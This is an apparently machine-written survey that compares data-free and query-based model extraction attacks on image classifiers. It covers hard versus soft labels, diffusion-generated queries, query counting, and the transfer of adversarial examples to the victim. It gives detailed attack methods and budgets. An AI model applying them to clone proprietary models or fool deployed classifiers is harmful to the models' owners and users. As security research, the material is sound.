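DFME compares these scores with the clone's scores $s_i$ using the L1 loss, $\sum_i |v_i^{*} - s_i|$. Its gradient on each clone score is +1 or −1, however small the remaining error is. In the example, the clone's centred scores are 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96, so the gradient is (1, −1, 1). The gradient of the KL divergence, by contrast, shrinks as the clone approaches the victim. DFME trains its generator on the same loss as its clone, so a vanishing gradient would leave the generator with no training signal.

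The choice of loss had a large effect on DFME. On CIFAR-10, with 20 million queries, it reached 88.1% with the L1 loss and 76.7% with the KL divergence. It reached 73.2% with plain log-probabilities in place of the recovered scores.

MAZE may have worked better with the KL divergence than these results suggest. MAZE originally reported 89.85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 30 million queries, against a victim with 92.26%. The DFME researchers reached only 45.6% when they tried to reproduce the attack, and MAZE's researchers declined to share their code. Sanyal and colleagues list the 45.6% as MAZE's result without mentioning the higher figure. DFME reached 89.9% after 30 million queries, so the two attacks' original results are about equal, although the victims and clones differ.

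### Searching with a fixed generator

Black-Box Ripper (2020) is the closest soft-label counterpart to DFMS-HL because it also pretrains a generator on proxy images. The generator then stays fixed while the attack searches for generator inputs that produce useful images.

Bărbălău and colleagues pick a class and draw 30 lists of random numbers. The generator turns each list into an image, and the victim returns its probabilities. The search keeps the ten lists whose images bring the victim closest to full confidence in the chosen class, and replaces the other 20 with randomly altered copies of those ten. It stops when the squared error falls below 0.02, or after ten rounds. The clone then trains on the best image, with the victim's probabilities as its target.

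This search needs probabilities. If one image raises the victim's probability for the chosen class from 5% to 20%, the search can keep that image and build on it. With hard labels, every image that the victim assigns to another class has the same squared error of 2, so the search would have no way to tell which of them is closer until it found an image of the chosen class by chance. Bărbălău and colleagues note that limiting access to the probabilities would impede the search.

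Their ablations measure the effect of this steering, because the clones train on probabilities with or without the search. One victim classified photographs of ten monkey species with 77.4% accuracy. The search raised the clone's accuracy from 57.3% to 69.4% with a generator pretrained on celebrity faces, and from 65.0% to 71.6% with one pretrained on cats and dogs. One search ended with an image of a cat among leaves and branches, to which the victim assigned a 99.37% probability of being a common squirrel monkey. Photographs of that species often show it on branches, so the victim had probably learned to rely partly on the background.

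Sanyal and colleagues compare Black-Box Ripper with DFMS-HL on an AlexNet victim with about 82.5% accuracy. With 40 CIFAR-100 classes as proxy data, the two are almost equal, at 76.5% for Black-Box Ripper and 76.02% for DFMS-HL. With ten classes, Black-Box Ripper reaches 77.9% and DFMS-HL reaches 71.36%.

Only part of Black-Box Ripper's lead over DFMS-HL comes from the probabilities. Black-Box Ripper did better with ten classes than with 40, which is hard to explain unless the generator matters. Bărbălău and colleagues used a progressively grown GAN for ten classes and a different GAN for 40, while DFMS-HL used the simpler DCGAN throughout. The two methods may also have used different sets of ten classes, and in DeGAN's experiments the choice of classes alone changed accuracy by almost ten points.

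Black-Box Ripper also had no query limit. One search takes 30 queries if an early image is good enough, and about 230 if it runs for all ten rounds and reuses the outputs for images kept from earlier rounds. DFMS-HL's 8 million queries would therefore produce between 35,000 and 267,000 of Black-Box Ripper's training images. Even with this extra freedom, Black-Box Ripper gained only half a point with 40 classes, which suggests that the clone's gradients are a good enough guide when the proxy images are varied.

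### Rebuilding soft labels from hard ones

A victim model that returns only labels still reveals its probabilities indirectly, through the positions of its decision boundaries. The ZSDB3KD attack (Wang, 2021, *Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation from a Decision-Based Black-Box Model*) uses these positions to rebuild soft labels. It assigns a higher probability for "dog" to an image close to the boundary with "dog" than to one far from it.

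To find the distance, Wang takes an image that the victim labels as a cat and another that it labels as a dog. A binary search along the line between them finds a point where the label changes. Tiny nudges often change the label there, unlike in the middle of a class. Wang tries 200 random nudges, gives each a sign according to whether the victim labels the result a dog, and averages the signed nudges to estimate the direction of the boundary. Wang then takes a small step in that direction and runs another binary search to find a boundary point closer to the cat. Wang repeats this until the distance stops shrinking or the queries run out.

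If $r_n$ is the distance to class $n$ and $S$ is the sum of $1/r_n$ over all the other classes, the scores are

$$a_n = \frac{1/r_n}{S^2} \ \text{ for the other classes}, \qquad a_{own} = \frac{1}{S} \ \text{ for the image's own class}$$

A softmax turns these scores into probabilities. With three classes and distances of 1 and 4, $S$ is 1.25 and the scores are 0.80, 0.64 and 0.16. At Wang's temperature of 0.3, the probabilities are 0.59, 0.34 and 0.07. Doubling both distances raises the first probability to 0.74, because the image is now farther from the other two classes.

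These rebuilt labels work about as well as the teacher's actual probabilities when the student has the original training images. On CIFAR-10, a small AlexNet reached 77.28% accuracy with the true labels alone, 77.81% when it also had the teacher's probabilities, and 78.30% with rebuilt probabilities instead. On CIFAR-100, the figures for a ResNet-18 were 75.91%, 77.18% and 77.31%, in the same order. Wang reports the best result over several query counts, so the small lead of the rebuilt labels may not be a real advantage. Soft labels of either kind added less than 1.5 points in these tests, where the student had the original images and correct labels.

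Without training images, the attack is much weaker and needs far more queries. Wang starts from noise and moves it away from the decision boundaries, assuming that training images lie far from them. On CIFAR-10, ZSDB3KD used 4 billion queries for 80,000 images, or 50,000 per image. The clone reached 59.46% against an AlexNet victim with 79.30%, while DFMS-HL reached 67.03% with drawn shapes against a slightly better victim. Most of ZSDB3KD's queries probably aren't needed for the labels, because Wang got good results on real images with about 100 queries per label. But for an attacker with a generator, labelling a new image seems a better use of a query than refining the label of an old one.

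Wang also tried plain noise as input. The clone reached 13.53% accuracy with hard labels and 14.79% with probabilities, so probabilities help little if the images are bad enough.

### Paired results

Several papers ran the same attack with both hard and soft labels. DFMS-SL, the soft-label version of DFMS-HL, trains the clone using DFME's recovered scores and L1 loss. Zhang and colleagues adapted CMI, a distillation method with full access to the victim, to hard labels. Their soft-label version uses raw scores.

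| Attack | Victim's dataset | Probabilities or scores | Hard labels | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFMS, drawn shapes | CIFAR-10 | 91.24% | 84.51% | 6.73 |
| DFMS, 10 CIFAR-100 classes | CIFAR-10 | 90.88% | 85.53% | 5.35 |
| DFMS, 40 CIFAR-100 classes | CIFAR-10 | 93.96% | 92.06% | 1.90 |
| DFMS, rerun by Beetham and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 88.51% | 79.61% | 8.90 |
| DFMS, same rerun | CIFAR-100 | 44.86% | 35.78% | 9.08 |
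| DisGUIDE | CIFAR-100 | about 69.5% | 62.0% | about 7.4 |
| CaBaGE | CIFAR-100 | 76.0% | about 67.8% | about 8.2 |
| CMI, full access | MNIST | 98.20% | 86.53% | 11.67 |
| CMI, full access | CIFAR-10 | 92.22% | 76.17% | 16.05 |
| CMI, full access | CIFAR-100 | 74.47% | 63.45% | 11.02 |

Rosenthal and colleagues report that CaBaGE's gains over DisGUIDE on CIFAR-100 were 6.49 with probabilities and 5.73 with hard labels. The approximate figures come from reading these gains as percentage points. In the hard-label runs, CaBaGE also had to discover the number of classes, which may have lowered its accuracy somewhat.

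Beetham and colleagues compared DFME with their Dual Students attack on six datasets, including GTSRB, which contains photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The budget was 20 million queries for the two CIFAR datasets and 2 million for the others.

| Dataset | DFME, probabilities | DFME, hard labels | Dual Students, probabilities | Dual Students, hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.15% | 97.85% | 99.36% | 99.25% |
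| SVHN | 95.33% | 93.87% | 95.72% | 95.43% |
| GTSRB | 96.35% | 85.69% | 96.40% | 93.20% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 85.17% | 48.91% | 91.17% | 80.53% |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.10% | 68.40% | 91.34% | 78.72% |
| CIFAR-100 | 26.46% | 6.91% | 45.32% | 9.77% |

For Dual Students, the gap ranges from 0.1 points on MNIST to 35.6 on CIFAR-100. MNIST's digits are easy enough that millions of hard labels describe the classes almost completely. The number of classes doesn't fully explain the differences, because the gap is larger for Fashion-MNIST, which has ten classes, than for GTSRB, which has 43.

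The collapse on CIFAR-100 probably comes more from missing classes, which do the most harm with hard labels, than from the information in each answer. DisGUIDE has the class-diversity loss that Dual Students lacks, and its gap on the same dataset is only about 7 points.

### Separating the causes

DFMS-SL had 20 million queries, while DFMS-HL had 8 million. The extra queries probably explain little of the difference, because DFMS-HL's accuracy levelled off within 8 million queries when Sanyal and colleagues tested it with shapes and an AlexNet victim. When Beetham and colleagues reran both versions with 20 million queries each, the gap was still 8.90 points. However, their hard-label result fell further below the published one than their soft-label result did, so their figure for the gap may be too high.

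The loss matters more. In their supplement, Sanyal and colleagues replaced the L1 loss of DFMS-SL with the KL divergence, and accuracy with shapes fell from 91.24% to 88.40%. For the clone, the KL divergence has the same gradient as cross-entropy, because the two differ only by a term that depends on the victim alone. This makes the KL version fairer to compare with DFMS-HL, which uses cross-entropy. The KL version beats DFMS-HL by 3.89 points, some of which may still come from the extra queries.

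The other 2.84 points come from the L1 loss. An attacker with only hard labels can't use this loss, because it requires the recovered scores. So probabilities can improve the attack by up to 6.7 points with the L1 loss, but by at most 3.9 if they only replace the hard labels in the usual loss.

Evidence from outside model stealing suggests that probabilities add a similar amount or less. In Frank and Davis's test with shader images, which kept the generator the same, probabilities added 2.3 points on CIFAR-10. In Wang's experiments with the original training images, probabilities added 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 on CIFAR-100.

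Probabilities help about equally with all three proxy sets, measured by the share of the clone's accuracy shortfall they remove. The victim's accuracy is about 95.6%, and DFMS-HL falls short of it by 3.5 points with 40 proxy classes, 10.1 with ten classes and 11.1 with shapes. DFMS-SL cuts each of these shortfalls by between 53% and 61%. Its gain over DFMS-HL is only 1.90 points with the varied photographs of the 40-class set, but the clone also has less left to gain there.

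DFME loses more than DFMS when probabilities are unavailable, because it also uses them to estimate the gradients that guide its generator. DFMS-SL and Dual Students guide their generators with clones even when they have probabilities, and both beat DFME on CIFAR-10 with the same 20 million queries. For attacks that train their generator, probabilities therefore help mainly as training targets for the clone, rather than as a way to estimate gradients.

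This also helps explain why the L1 loss added 11.4 points for DFME but only 2.8 for DFMS-SL. A vanishing gradient weakens both the clone's training and the generator's in DFME, but only the clone's in DFMS-SL, because the generator there has its own losses.

The gaps for CMI are harder to interpret. The method has full access to the victim in both versions, so steering shouldn't account for the 16 points it loses on CIFAR-10. A likelier reason is the small budget of 250,000 queries, since each answer matters more when there are fewer. CMI was also designed for raw scores before Zhang and colleagues adapted it, and it may suit hard labels poorly.

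Probabilities may save more queries than the accuracies suggest. *Data-Free Model Extraction* also trained clones without a generator, using the victim's probabilities for at most 50,000 different photographs. With CIFAR-100 as the source, the clone reached 93.5% on CIFAR-10, higher than DFMS-HL's 92.06% after 8 million queries. That result used all of CIFAR-100, including classes close to those of CIFAR-10, and the best of several temperatures and learning schedules. Similar experiments gave 82.56% in *MAZE* and 88.8% in the work of Liu and colleagues, so tuning seems to matter a lot. With SVHN's photographs of house numbers as queries, the tuned clone reached 66.6%, compared with the 36.9% that Liu and colleagues found.

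### Fooling the victim

An attacker who wants adversarial examples loses more from hard labels than the clones' accuracies suggest. Beetham and colleagues built adversarial examples on each CIFAR-10 clone using projected gradient descent, which changes each pixel in many small steps. They limited each pixel's total change to 3 of the 255 brightness levels, then counted how often the examples fooled the victim.

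| Clone | Success with probabilities | Success with hard labels |
|---|---|---|
| DFME | 83.59% | 54.71% |
| Dual Students | 91.04% | 62.21% |
| DFMS | 81.97% | 72.40% |

With hard labels instead of probabilities, Dual Students' clone accuracy fell by 12.6 percentage points, while the success rate of its adversarial examples against the victim fell by 28.8 points. Adversarial examples depend on the exact position of the decision boundaries, and probabilities contain far more information about that position than labels do. The hard-label clones were still useful for making adversarial examples. Examples from the weakest one succeeded about as often as those from a separate model trained on the victim's own training data without any queries, whose success rate was 55.01%.

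## Text-to-image models as the source of queries

DFMS-HL, by Sanyal and colleagues, starts with a small generator trained on a few thousand to tens of thousands of proxy images, then sends the victim millions of queries. Several attacks since 2023 have instead used a public text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion, trained on billions of captioned images from the web. An attacker can prompt it for pictures of frogs, for example. This can cut the number of queries from millions to thousands. However, the pretraining images are no longer unrelated to the victim's classes, and much of what the clone learns may not come from the victim.

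### Denoising and prompting

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. Training mixes a picture $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\;\epsilon$$

The number $a_t$ falls from almost 1 (a clean picture) to almost 0 (pure noise) as the step $t$ increases. A network learns to predict $\epsilon$ from $x_t$, the step and the picture's caption. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes some of the predicted noise at each of a few dozen steps. The user's text, called the prompt, replaces the caption and steers every step. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed picture of $4 \times 64 \times 64 = 16{,}384$ numbers, which a decoder expands to 512 by 512 pixels. The space of these compressed pictures is its latent space.

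Prompting a text-to-image model achieves much of what DFMS-HL's losses were for. Asking for equally many pictures of each class roughly balances the classes, and the pictures look realistic without a discriminator, so the attacker doesn't have to train a generator. The class named in the prompt is also a better assigned label than IDEAL's. A text-to-image model learns the link between the word "ship" and the picture from captions on the web, whereas in IDEAL the clone's predictions determined what counted as a ship.

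Diffusion alone doesn't give the attacker this outside knowledge. In DFMS-DG, the GAN-diffusion hybrid that Wang and Luan describe, denoising may improve the generator's images, but how well the generator can depict the victim's classes still depends on its training images.

### Accuracy before the first query

In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated 200,000 pictures per dataset, using the prompt "a photo of a" followed by the class name. For CIFAR-10, they shrank the pictures to 32 by 32 pixels. They first trained a ResNet-18 clone on the pictures, with the prompted classes as labels. They then selected the same number of pictures from each class, queried the victim once with each, and continued training the clone on the returned labels.

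On CIFAR-10, the clone reached 80.6% accuracy with no queries, 81.51% with 5,000, 84.22% with 10,000 and 87.86% with 200,000. On CIFAR-100, it reached 45.5% with no queries and 60.51% with 150,000.

The paper gives the CIFAR-10 result for 5,000 queries as 81.51%, 81.58%, 81.8% and 87% in different places. Two results tables have 81.51%, and 87% is hard to reconcile with the 84.22% reported for 10,000 queries. The two no-query figures appear only in the discussion of a graph, not in any table.

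An ablation separates the two stages of training. The victims are ResNet-34s.

| Labels used to train the clone | CIFAR-10, 5,000 queries | CIFAR-100, 150,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted classes only (no queries) | 80.6% | 45.5% |
| Victim's labels only | 47.9% | 43.4% |
| Prompted classes, then victim's labels | 81.51% | 60.51% |
| Victim's own accuracy | 93.92% | 79.89% |

On CIFAR-10, 5,000 queries raise the clone's accuracy by less than one percentage point, so nearly all the accuracy comes from the image model and the known class names. This is clearer still on ImageSquawk, a set of ten bird classes from ImageNet, where the clone reached 73.64% accuracy with 30 queries. Thirty hard labels carry at most 100 bits, which is far too little information for a network to learn what ten kinds of bird look like.

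The victim seems to matter more on CIFAR-100, where accuracy rises by 15 points when its labels are added, though some of that gain may come from the extra training. The 150,000 queries cover three quarters of the 200,000 pictures, so the second stage mostly relabels pictures the clone was already trained on. If the victim's labels were much better than the prompted classes, a clone trained on them alone should have beaten 45.5%, but it reached 43.4%. A fair control would repeat the second stage with the prompted classes as labels, but Shi and colleagues don't report one.

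The victim's labels appeared to help more in an earlier experiment. Hondru and Ionescu (2023), in *Towards Few-Call Model Stealing via Active Self-Paced Knowledge Distillation*, used GLIDE, another text-to-image model, to attack a CIFAR-10 victim. With 4,096 pictures per class, their clone agreed with the victim on 52.68% of test images when it trained with the prompted classes as labels, and on 75.37% when it trained with the victim's labels. The first figure may be too low, because with 16 or fewer pictures per class the no-query clone scored about 8%, below the 10% expected from guessing, which suggests a problem with its training. They also used about 41,000 pictures rather than 200,000, and the public version of GLIDE was trained on heavily filtered data. A no-query result therefore depends as much on the image model and the number of pictures as on the victim's classes.

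The diffusion attack needs far fewer queries than DFMS-HL, but its best result on CIFAR-10 is below the 92.06% that DFMS-HL reached with related photographs. Shi and colleagues report only 11.17% for DFMS-HL with 5,000 queries. This is unsurprising because DFMS-HL normally uses 50,000 queries on its initial clone alone.

### A copy or an independent classifier

The clone with 80.6% accuracy was trained without querying the victim, so it isn't a copy. It still agrees with the victim on at least 74.5% of the test images, because both are usually right. A high score after a few thousand queries is therefore weak evidence of stealing. The improvement over the no-query classifier is a better measure, and for CIFAR-10 it is 0.9 points with 5,000 queries and 7.3 points with 200,000.

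Whether the distinction matters depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who only wants to avoid paying for a frog detector can use a classifier trained with or without the victim's answers, and limits on the victim's query interface can't prevent them from training one without queries. But a classifier trained without the victim's answers can't leak the victim's private training data, and it reproduces the victim's particular mistakes only by coincidence.

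Adversarial examples don't settle the question either. Shi and colleagues tested clones saved during the first stage, before any queries. The share of adversarial examples that fooled the victim rose quickly over the first five epochs, then declined while the clone's accuracy kept improving. So an independent classifier can help fool the victim, and a more accurate one isn't necessarily better at it.

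Training the clone on the victim's probabilities instead of hard labels seems to make later adversarial examples more effective. With 150,000 queries on CIFAR-10, those from one standard method fooled the victim 98.68% of the time when the clone had trained on probabilities, and 70.79% when it had trained on hard labels. Both clones used the same image model and prompts, so those can't explain the 28-point gap, which is about the same as the one Beetham and colleagues found for Dual Students.

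### Attacks without class names

Some victim models return a class number instead of a name, and even a known name can make a poor prompt. EuroSAT, for example, contains satellite images of ten kinds of land use, but a text-to-image model asked for a photo of a "river" will usually produce a view from the bank.

*Stealix* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the class names with one real image per class. Using a feature space shared by text and images, it searches for a prompt that is similar to the real image and to generated images the victim assigned to the target class, but dissimilar to generated images the victim assigned to other classes. Stable Diffusion generates ten images from each prompt, and the victim labels them. The share assigned to the target class is the prompt's score, called prompt consistency. A genetic algorithm keeps and recombines the sets of example images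 that led to high-scoring prompts. With 500 queries per class, the attack can test 50 prompts per class.

All of this works with hard labels. In one test, the real image for the class "person" also showed a dog, and the first prompt produced pictures of dogs. The victim model labeled none of them "person", so the attack used one as a negative example. The victim labeled all the pictures from the next prompt "person".

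The table shows the clone's accuracy with 500 queries per class. PASCAL VOC photographs often show several objects, and DomainNet mixes photographs with paintings, sketches and other styles. The unrelated images were satellite images for the CIFAR-10 victim and CIFAR-10 photographs for the other victims.

| Source of queries | CIFAR-10 | EuroSAT | PASCAL VOC | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated images | 24.4% | 40.1% | 22.3% | 39.3% |
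| Class-name prompts | 27.4% | 51.2% | 24.0% | 31.9% |
| Stealix | 49.6% | 65.9% | 40.0% | 48.4% |
| Victim's own training images | 76.7% | 95.6% | 34.6% | 74.6% |

Stealix beats class-name prompts even on CIFAR-10, where the names are clear. Zhuang and colleagues attribute the gap to variety. By their measure, Stealix's pictures covered 76% of the range of real CIFAR-10 images, compared with 40% for class-name prompts. How well the pictures matched the intended class doesn't explain the gap, because the victim assigned similar shares of both methods' pictures to that class, nearly all of them in the case of Stealix. The victim's answers also help, since accuracy fell from 49.6% to 33.8% when the researchers based the prompts only on the real image.

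The high consistency also suggests that queries add so little in the attack by Shi and colleagues because the victim model usually returns the class named in the prompt.

The two papers report different results for class-name prompts. With 5,000 queries and no pretraining on generated pictures, the clone reached 27.4% in one and 47.9% in the other, although both used Stable Diffusion, a ResNet-34 victim and a ResNet-18 clone. Zhuang and colleagues trained their clones for 50 epochs without tuning, which may account for some of the difference. The larger gap, between 27.4% and 81.51%, probably comes mostly from pretraining on 200,000 generated pictures whose labels required no queries. A clone trained on 5,000 of the victim's own training images reached only 76.7%, less than Shi and colleagues' classifier reached with no queries.

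Stealix uses few queries but a lot of computing time. On EuroSAT, it took 6.3 hours on one graphics processor, while DFME took 4.5 hours for 20 million queries.

### Searching the latent space

*DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, 2026) searches the latent space of a frozen Stable Diffusion v1.5 for images on which the victim model's predictions are uncertain. The attack uses no class names or real images, and the paper describes no text prompt.

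Searching all 16,384 dimensions would take too many queries, so DiMEx searches a much smaller space and uses a fixed random matrix to turn each point into a full latent vector. It chooses points by Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and picks the next point where the score is likely to be high or is still very uncertain. DiMEx adds small random changes to the chosen vector, turns the results into a batch of similar pictures and sends them to the victim. The clone later trains on all the answers.

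The score is the entropy of the victim's output. If the victim gives two classes probability 0.5 each, the entropy is 0.69. With a hard label, one class has probability 1, so the entropy is always zero. The search then cannot rank the pictures and can only spread its points around. The attacker could instead measure how often the labels vary within a batch of similar pictures, since a mix of "cat" and "dog" would mean a boundary is near. However, the published algorithm computes the entropy only at the central point.

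The results are consistent with this weakness. The table shows the clone's agreement with a CIFAR-10 victim and includes Knockoff Nets, which has no such entropy search, for comparison.

| Queries | DiMEx, hard labels | DiMEx, probabilities | Knockoff Nets, hard labels | Knockoff Nets, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 41.5% | 58.3% | 35.4% | 41.2% |
| 10,000 | 68.9% | 79.4% | 55.2% | 62.1% |
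| 100,000 | 83.1% | 88.5% | 79.2% | 83.5% |

At 2,000 queries, receiving probabilities instead of hard labels improves DiMEx by 16.8 points but Knockoff Nets by only 5.8. The 11-point difference may come from DiMEx's search, which needs probabilities to guide it. At 100,000 queries, the gains are 5.4 and 4.3 points, so the search appears to matter mainly when queries are scarce. DiMEx still beats Knockoff Nets with hard labels, probably because of its image model, since hard labels can't guide the search.

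The absolute numbers are harder to trust. Thesia and Suthar report that DFME reached 85.2% agreement with 100,000 hard-label queries. Beetham and colleagues got 68.40% accuracy from DFME with 20 million queries, and Zhuang and colleagues got 23.7% with the same number after rounding pixels to ordinary image values. Rounding alone had lowered DFME's accuracy from 87.4% to 76.4% when the victim returned probabilities. The difference between agreement and accuracy can't explain a gap this large. The paper doesn't say whether the clones in the DiMEx experiments started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, as the victims did. Pretrained weights would have helped every attack in the comparison.

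With 10,000 hard-label queries, DiMEx reached 68.9% agreement, while the attack by Shi and colleagues reached 84.22% accuracy. The setups differ, but the gap suggests that knowing the class names helps more than searching the latent space without them.

### Specialised images

CIFAR-10 is an easy case for a text-to-image model because the web has many captioned pictures of cats and trucks. The classifiers most worth stealing may be ones trained on images that are rare online. Hondru and Ionescu compared generated pictures with real ones using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far apart two sets of images are in the feature space of a standard network. The distance was 30.58 for pictures of food and 47.45 for CIFAR-10 classes, both made with Stable Diffusion. It was 173.53 for facial expressions, even with the newer SDXL.

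A better description doesn't always fix this, as satellite images show. For EuroSAT's "residential" class, another AI model generated the prompt "an aerial view of a residential area" from a real example. The victim assigned only 8.8% of the resulting pictures to that class, compared with 71.0% for a prompt found by Stealix. Over all ten classes, prompts generated from real examples in this way gave a clone with 55.2% accuracy, compared with 65.9% for Stealix. So the image model could produce more useful satellite pictures than it did from a sensible description.

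Feedback from the victim can't supply knowledge that the image model lacks, and medical images are a likely example. Zhuang and colleagues tested Stealix on two medical datasets, which they describe as difficult to attack because the diffusion model has limited knowledge of medicine. An attacker who can't generate a plausible tissue slide also can't rely on a strong classifier built without queries, so more of the clone's accuracy has to come from the victim's labels.

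## Measuring a clone and counting its queries

Accuracy alone can't distinguish a copy from an independent model, because one classifier gets 80.6% of CIFAR-10's test images right without a single query. Each of the other measures researchers use can also mislead. Query counts are also hard to compare, because papers count queries differently and the same attack gets very different scores in different papers.

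### Accuracy and agreement

Test accuracy measures how often the clone's answers match the true labels, and agreement measures how often they match the victim's answers. Zhao and colleagues call closeness to the victim "fidelity". According to Nguyen and colleagues, a thief who wants a free classifier needs accuracy, while an attacker planning further attacks needs a clone that also repeats the victim's wrong answers.

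Suppose a victim classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly, and two clones each classify 80 correctly:

| | The 90 images the victim gets right | The 10 images the victim gets wrong | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone A | 80 right, 10 wrong | Same wrong answer as the victim on all 10 | 80% | 90% |
| Clone B | 70 right, 20 wrong | Right on all 10 | 80% | 70% |

Clone A repeats every one of the victim's mistakes. Clone B repeats none, and someone could have trained it without the victim.

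If the victim's accuracy is $v$ and the clone's is $c$, their agreement lies between $v + c - 1$ and $1 - |v - c|$. This range can be wide. On CIFAR-100, CaBaGE's hard-label clone reached 64.45% accuracy and its victim had 77.52%, so their agreement could be anywhere from 42% to 87%. Rosenthal and colleagues measured it at 70.54%.

That figure also puts a lower bound on how many of the victim's mistakes the clone copied. Clone and victim can both be right on at most 64.45% of the images, so they gave the same wrong answer on at least another 6.09%, which is at least 27% of the victim's mistakes. When the victim returned probabilities, the clone's accuracy was 75.96% and its agreement with the victim was 89.56%, so it copied at least 60% of the mistakes. Both shares are lower bounds, but probabilities seem to make the clone copy many more mistakes, which the accuracies don't show.

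CaBaGE's 64.45% is 5.73 points above the DisGUIDE score of 58.72% that Rosenthal and colleagues compared it with. Probabilities therefore add 11.5 points to CaBaGE's score on CIFAR-100. Adding the published gain to DisGUIDE's 62.04% instead would wrongly give CaBaGE about 67.8% and reduce that difference to about 8 points.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two classifiers can agree by luck, especially when one class is very common. If a spam filter passes 95% of messages, a "clone" that passes everything agrees with it 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

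$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both models answered at random with their usual class frequencies. For the spam filter, $p_o$ and $p_e$ are both 0.95, so kappa is zero.

Kappa adds very little on CIFAR-10. The test set has equally many images of each class, so an accurate victim predicts each class about 10% of the time, and $p_e$ is about 0.1 whatever the clone predicts. With ten equally common classes, the two clones above would have kappas of 0.89 and 0.67, in the same order as their agreement.

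Kappa also doesn't correct for agreement between two models that have separately learned to recognise frogs. The classifier trained without queries has a kappa of at least 0.72 with its victim. The share of the victim's mistakes that a clone repeats would be better evidence of copying.

*Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation Towards Data-Free Model Stealing* reports a "consistency" score for each clone, which is almost certainly kappa rather than raw agreement. One MNIST clone has 11.62% accuracy but only 1.14% consistency. A victim that classifies nearly every digit correctly must agree with that clone on about 11% of images, which matches a kappa of 0.0114. By the same conversion, the 39.45% consistency of QEDG's CIFAR-10 clone corresponds to about 45.5% agreement.

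### Fooling the victim

The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples built using the clone that also fool the victim. It depends heavily on how much the attacker may change each image. The main QEDG tests on colour images allowed changes of up to 32 of the 255 brightness levels per pixel, more than ten times the limit Beetham and colleagues used.

When changes this large are allowed, even a nearly useless clone can have a high transfer rate. A DFME clone with 12.35% accuracy on CIFAR-10, barely better than guessing, produced examples that fooled the victim 59.76% of the time. On CIFAR-100, all six attacks in the comparison had transfer rates between 87% and 93%, though no clone was more than 22.32% accurate. Changes of this size probably disrupt a picture whatever their direction. A control with random changes of the same size would show how much the clone contributes, but the main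 tests don't include one.

Targeted examples, which must make the victim return one particular wrong class, are more informative. On CIFAR-10, DFME's targeted examples succeeded about 10% of the time, the rate random answers would give. QEDG's succeeded 31% to 32% of the time with methods that take many small steps. IDEAL's reached almost 31%, although its clone was ten points less accurate than QEDG's.

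### What the budgets buy

The table compares four attacks on CIFAR-10. The query counts for ZSDB3KD and DFMS-HL come from Sanyal and colleagues, and the DFMS-HL count includes 100,000 set-up queries. The costs are illustrative and assume $0.50 per 1,000 queries, the lowest price that Tramèr and colleagues recorded for Google's prediction service in 2016.

| Attack | Victim's answers | Queries | Clone accuracy | Cost at the 2016 price |
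|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZSDB3KD | Hard labels | 4 billion | 59.46% | $2,000,000 |
| DFME | Probabilities | 20 million | 88.10% | $10,000 |
| DFMS-HL, drawn shapes | Hard labels | 8.1 million | 84.51% | $4,050 |
| QEDG | Hard labels | 30,000 | 43.86% | $15 |

ZSDB3KD's victim was an AlexNet with 79.30% accuracy, while the others attacked ResNet-34s.

QEDG uses about 1/270 as many queries as DFMS-HL, but its clone gets more than half of the test images wrong. An attacker who wants a working classifier has little use for it, and one who knows the class names can do much better with a text-to-image model and no queries. QEDG has an advantage when queries are limited. In the QEDG paper's own comparison, it beat IDEAL, which reached 33.88% with 50,000 queries, and DFHL-RS, which reached 34.82% with a million. But DFHL-RS normally uses 38.4 million queries, so the comparison doesn't show which attack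 would do better with more queries.

A fair comparison holds either the number of queries or the accuracy fixed. Rosenthal and colleagues fixed the accuracy, counting how many hard-label queries CaBaGE needed to match DisGUIDE's final accuracy. CaBaGE needed 6.32 million queries on CIFAR-10 and 6.07 million on CIFAR-100, compared with 8 million and 10 million for DisGUIDE. The CIFAR-100 figure has a wide margin of error (±1.81 million).

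DFMS-HL's main advantage over ZSDB3KD is that its clones are more accurate at a similar query budget. Sanyal and colleagues present DFMS-HL's budget as a 500-fold saving over the 4 billion queries used by ZSDB3KD. But Zhang and colleagues ran ZSDB3KD on CIFAR-10 with 10 million queries and got 56.39% accuracy, only three points below the result with 4 billion. The victims may differ, but most of the 4 billion queries seem to have added very little accuracy.

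Some stated budgets are also too low. IDEAL reports 250,000 queries for CIFAR-10, but its code also sends uncounted copies of images, which could bring the total to as many as 40.5 million. When Rosenthal and colleagues removed the copies, accuracy fell from the published 68.82% to 20.40%. Undercounting may not explain the whole drop. On MNIST the code sends at most two versions of each image, yet accuracy against an AlexNet victim still fell from 96.51% to 66.30%. The rerun also used newly trained victims and a single random seed, either of which could have lowered the score.

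Failed attempts also use queries. *Data-Free Model Extraction* states that its query budgets exclude the tuning of settings such as learning rates, and that accuracy can be sensitive to these settings. An attacker who runs the full attack with ten different settings uses ten times the queries of a single attack.

Large query budgets also take time. Nguyen and colleagues made 10 million queries in 4.4 hours, at about 630 queries per second, in an attack on a victim they ran themselves. Through a service that allowed ten queries per second, the same attack would take more than 11 days, and one with 4 billion queries would take over 12 years.

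### One attack, many scores

DFME is a standard baseline for newer attacks, and its published results on CIFAR-10 vary enormously:

| Where reported | Victim's answers | Queries | DFME's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Data-Free Model Extraction* | Probabilities | 20 million | 88.10% accuracy |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Probabilities | 30 million | 59.09% accuracy |
| Zhang and colleagues, longer run | Not clearly stated | 10 million | 57.94% accuracy |
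| Zhang and colleagues, first comparison | Raw scores | 250,000 | 51.28% accuracy |
| Zhang and colleagues, main comparison | Probably hard labels | 250,000 | 37.91% accuracy |
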